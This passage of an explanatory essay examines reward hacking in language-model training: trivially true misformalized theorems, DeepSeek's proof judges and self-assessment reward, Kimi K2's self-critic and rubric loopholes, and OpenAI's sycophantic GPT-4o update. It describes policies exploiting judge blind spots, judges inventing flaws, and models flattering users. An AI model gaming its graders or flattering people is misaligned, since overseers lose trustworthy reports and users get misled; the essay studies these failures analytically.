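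A mistake in the other direction is worse for training. If the translator requires n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number qualifies, so the statement is trivially true. A proof of one or two lines then earns the full reward. The proof is valid, but it doesn't prove Fermat's theorem. Across thousands of automatically translated statements, training would favor a policy that found such mistakes.

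People can guard against this by reading the statement and the definitions it relies on, which are usually far shorter than the proof. The training program also has to reject proofs that add assumptions.

### A proof grader with its own grader

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. DeepSeek trained a model to judge these proofs, then trained a second model to check the first model's criticisms.

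The process began with 17,503 competition problems. A model wrote proofs, and experts scored a sample of them, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The first judge learned to list a proof's flaws and predict the expert's score. If it followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its predicted score and the expert's.

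Under this reward, a judge that gave a bad proof the right score could earn the full reward even if it had made up the flaws it described. The experts therefore scored a sample of the judge's criticisms too, and Shao and colleagues trained the second judge to predict those scores. They multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating of its criticisms.

The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first judge's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the second judge supplied both the reward and these ratings, so some of the rise could come from criticisms that scored higher without being better.

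Next, the policy learned to write a proof and then assess it:

reward = 0.76 × judge's score for the proof + 0.24 × (1 − difference between the policy's score and the judge's) × rating of the self-assessment

The table shows the reward in four cases, if the self-assessment gets the top rating of 1.

| The policy's proof | Judge's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
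| Fatal flaw, which the policy admits | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw, which the policy denies | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fatal flaw, which both judges miss | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The policy scores higher when it admits a flaw the judge can detect. In the last row, it gets full marks both for a false proof and for saying the proof is correct. The formula therefore rewards agreement with the judge, which is the same as honesty only when the judge is right.

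As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the first judge needed new examples. DeepSeek had this judge analyze each new proof many times and had the second judge vote on whether the reported flaws were real. If the second judge confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof received a 1. DeepSeek discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

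In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments but don't give a figure.

Repeated checking works well against random oversights. In DeepSeek's most demanding tests, the system searched until a proof passed 64 analyses or 16 rounds of revisions were complete. If a judge detects a certain flaw only 20% of the time and the checks are independent, the chance of missing it 64 times in a row is less than one in a million. But a judge that can't identify why a step is wrong can miss the flaw every time.

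Experts then graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the top human score was 90. This is good evidence that training on a judge's scores can produce correct proofs at this level. The results don't show how much the second judge contributed, because they come from the whole system, which used a great deal of computation on each problem.

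### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Developers often use rubrics to grade a poem or a piece of advice, which has no proof to check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends criteria that draw on expert knowledge, are weighted by importance, and can each be judged separately. Judges can still apply rubrics too loosely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports errors such as giving full credit when a reply met only one of two necessary conditions, and accepting fewer items than the rubric required.

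*How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) reports that reward hacking had spoiled most attempts to train models on such qualitative judgments. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried to do better with Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters.

Moonshot used exact checks for mathematics, logic and code. For creative writing and open-ended questions, its K2 model graded its own replies. Moonshot first trained K2 as a critic on examples of better and worse replies. During reinforcement learning, K2 wrote several replies to each request, and the critic compared them in pairs using rubrics for qualities such as clarity, relevance and objectivity. Replies that did better received higher rewards.

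Meanwhile, K2 was answering questions that had exact checks, and Moonshot kept training the critic on those answers and their results. This keeps the critic's training up to date as K2 changes, unlike a single audit at the start. If K2 began giving confident explanations for wrong arithmetic, for example, the exact checks would mark those answers wrong, and the critic could learn to score that style lower in other replies too.

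The method depends on the critic applying what it learns from checkable tasks to tasks that can't be checked exactly. A critic that gets better at spotting bad arithmetic may not get better at spotting a dull poem, and there is no exact check to correct its judgments of poems.

Moonshot also added rules to prevent particular kinds of reward hacking. Replies could not open by praising the user or explain why they were good replies. But the rules discouraged caveats such as "I might be wrong," and the rubrics favored a single clear answer. Moonshot acknowledged that K2 might therefore sound more certain than it should.

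K2 won 85% of the creative writing comparisons in a public test, but a model judged them. Liu and colleagues' policy also did well at creative writing in a public test while ignoring what users had asked for. People's opinions are better evidence, and by July 17, 2025, more than 3,000 blind votes had placed K2 fifth overall on a public leaderboard and first among open models. Neither result shows how much refreshing the critic helped.

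Moonshot and DeepSeek have both released newer models since their 2025 reports. Those reports describe designs that worked well enough to publish, so they can't be used to estimate how often similar designs fail.

### A thumbs-up from the user

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

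OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The case shows what can happen when a developer adds a reward that favors something other than the intended behavior. It isn't an example of a policy exploiting a model's verdicts, because the signal came from users.

OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings average 0.4 for the candid reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If users' ratings make up 10% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.54. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.60. With the same scores from each source, the flattering reply comes out ahead whenever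 users' ratings make up more than 37.5% of the total.

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's usual automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. However, one measure in that trial was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had become part of the reward. A policy that had learned to please users would do well on that measure, so the trial wasn't an independent check.

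Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the trial had gone well, and later called this the wrong decision. It finished the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI then started adding tests for flattery to its launch process. It promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when test results look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers who spend time talking to the model. For some launches, it planned an earlier trial in which volunteers would give direct feedback.

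The withdrawal shows that the failure happened on a very large scale, but its cause is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. The published account includes no comparison with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs-up signal, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.
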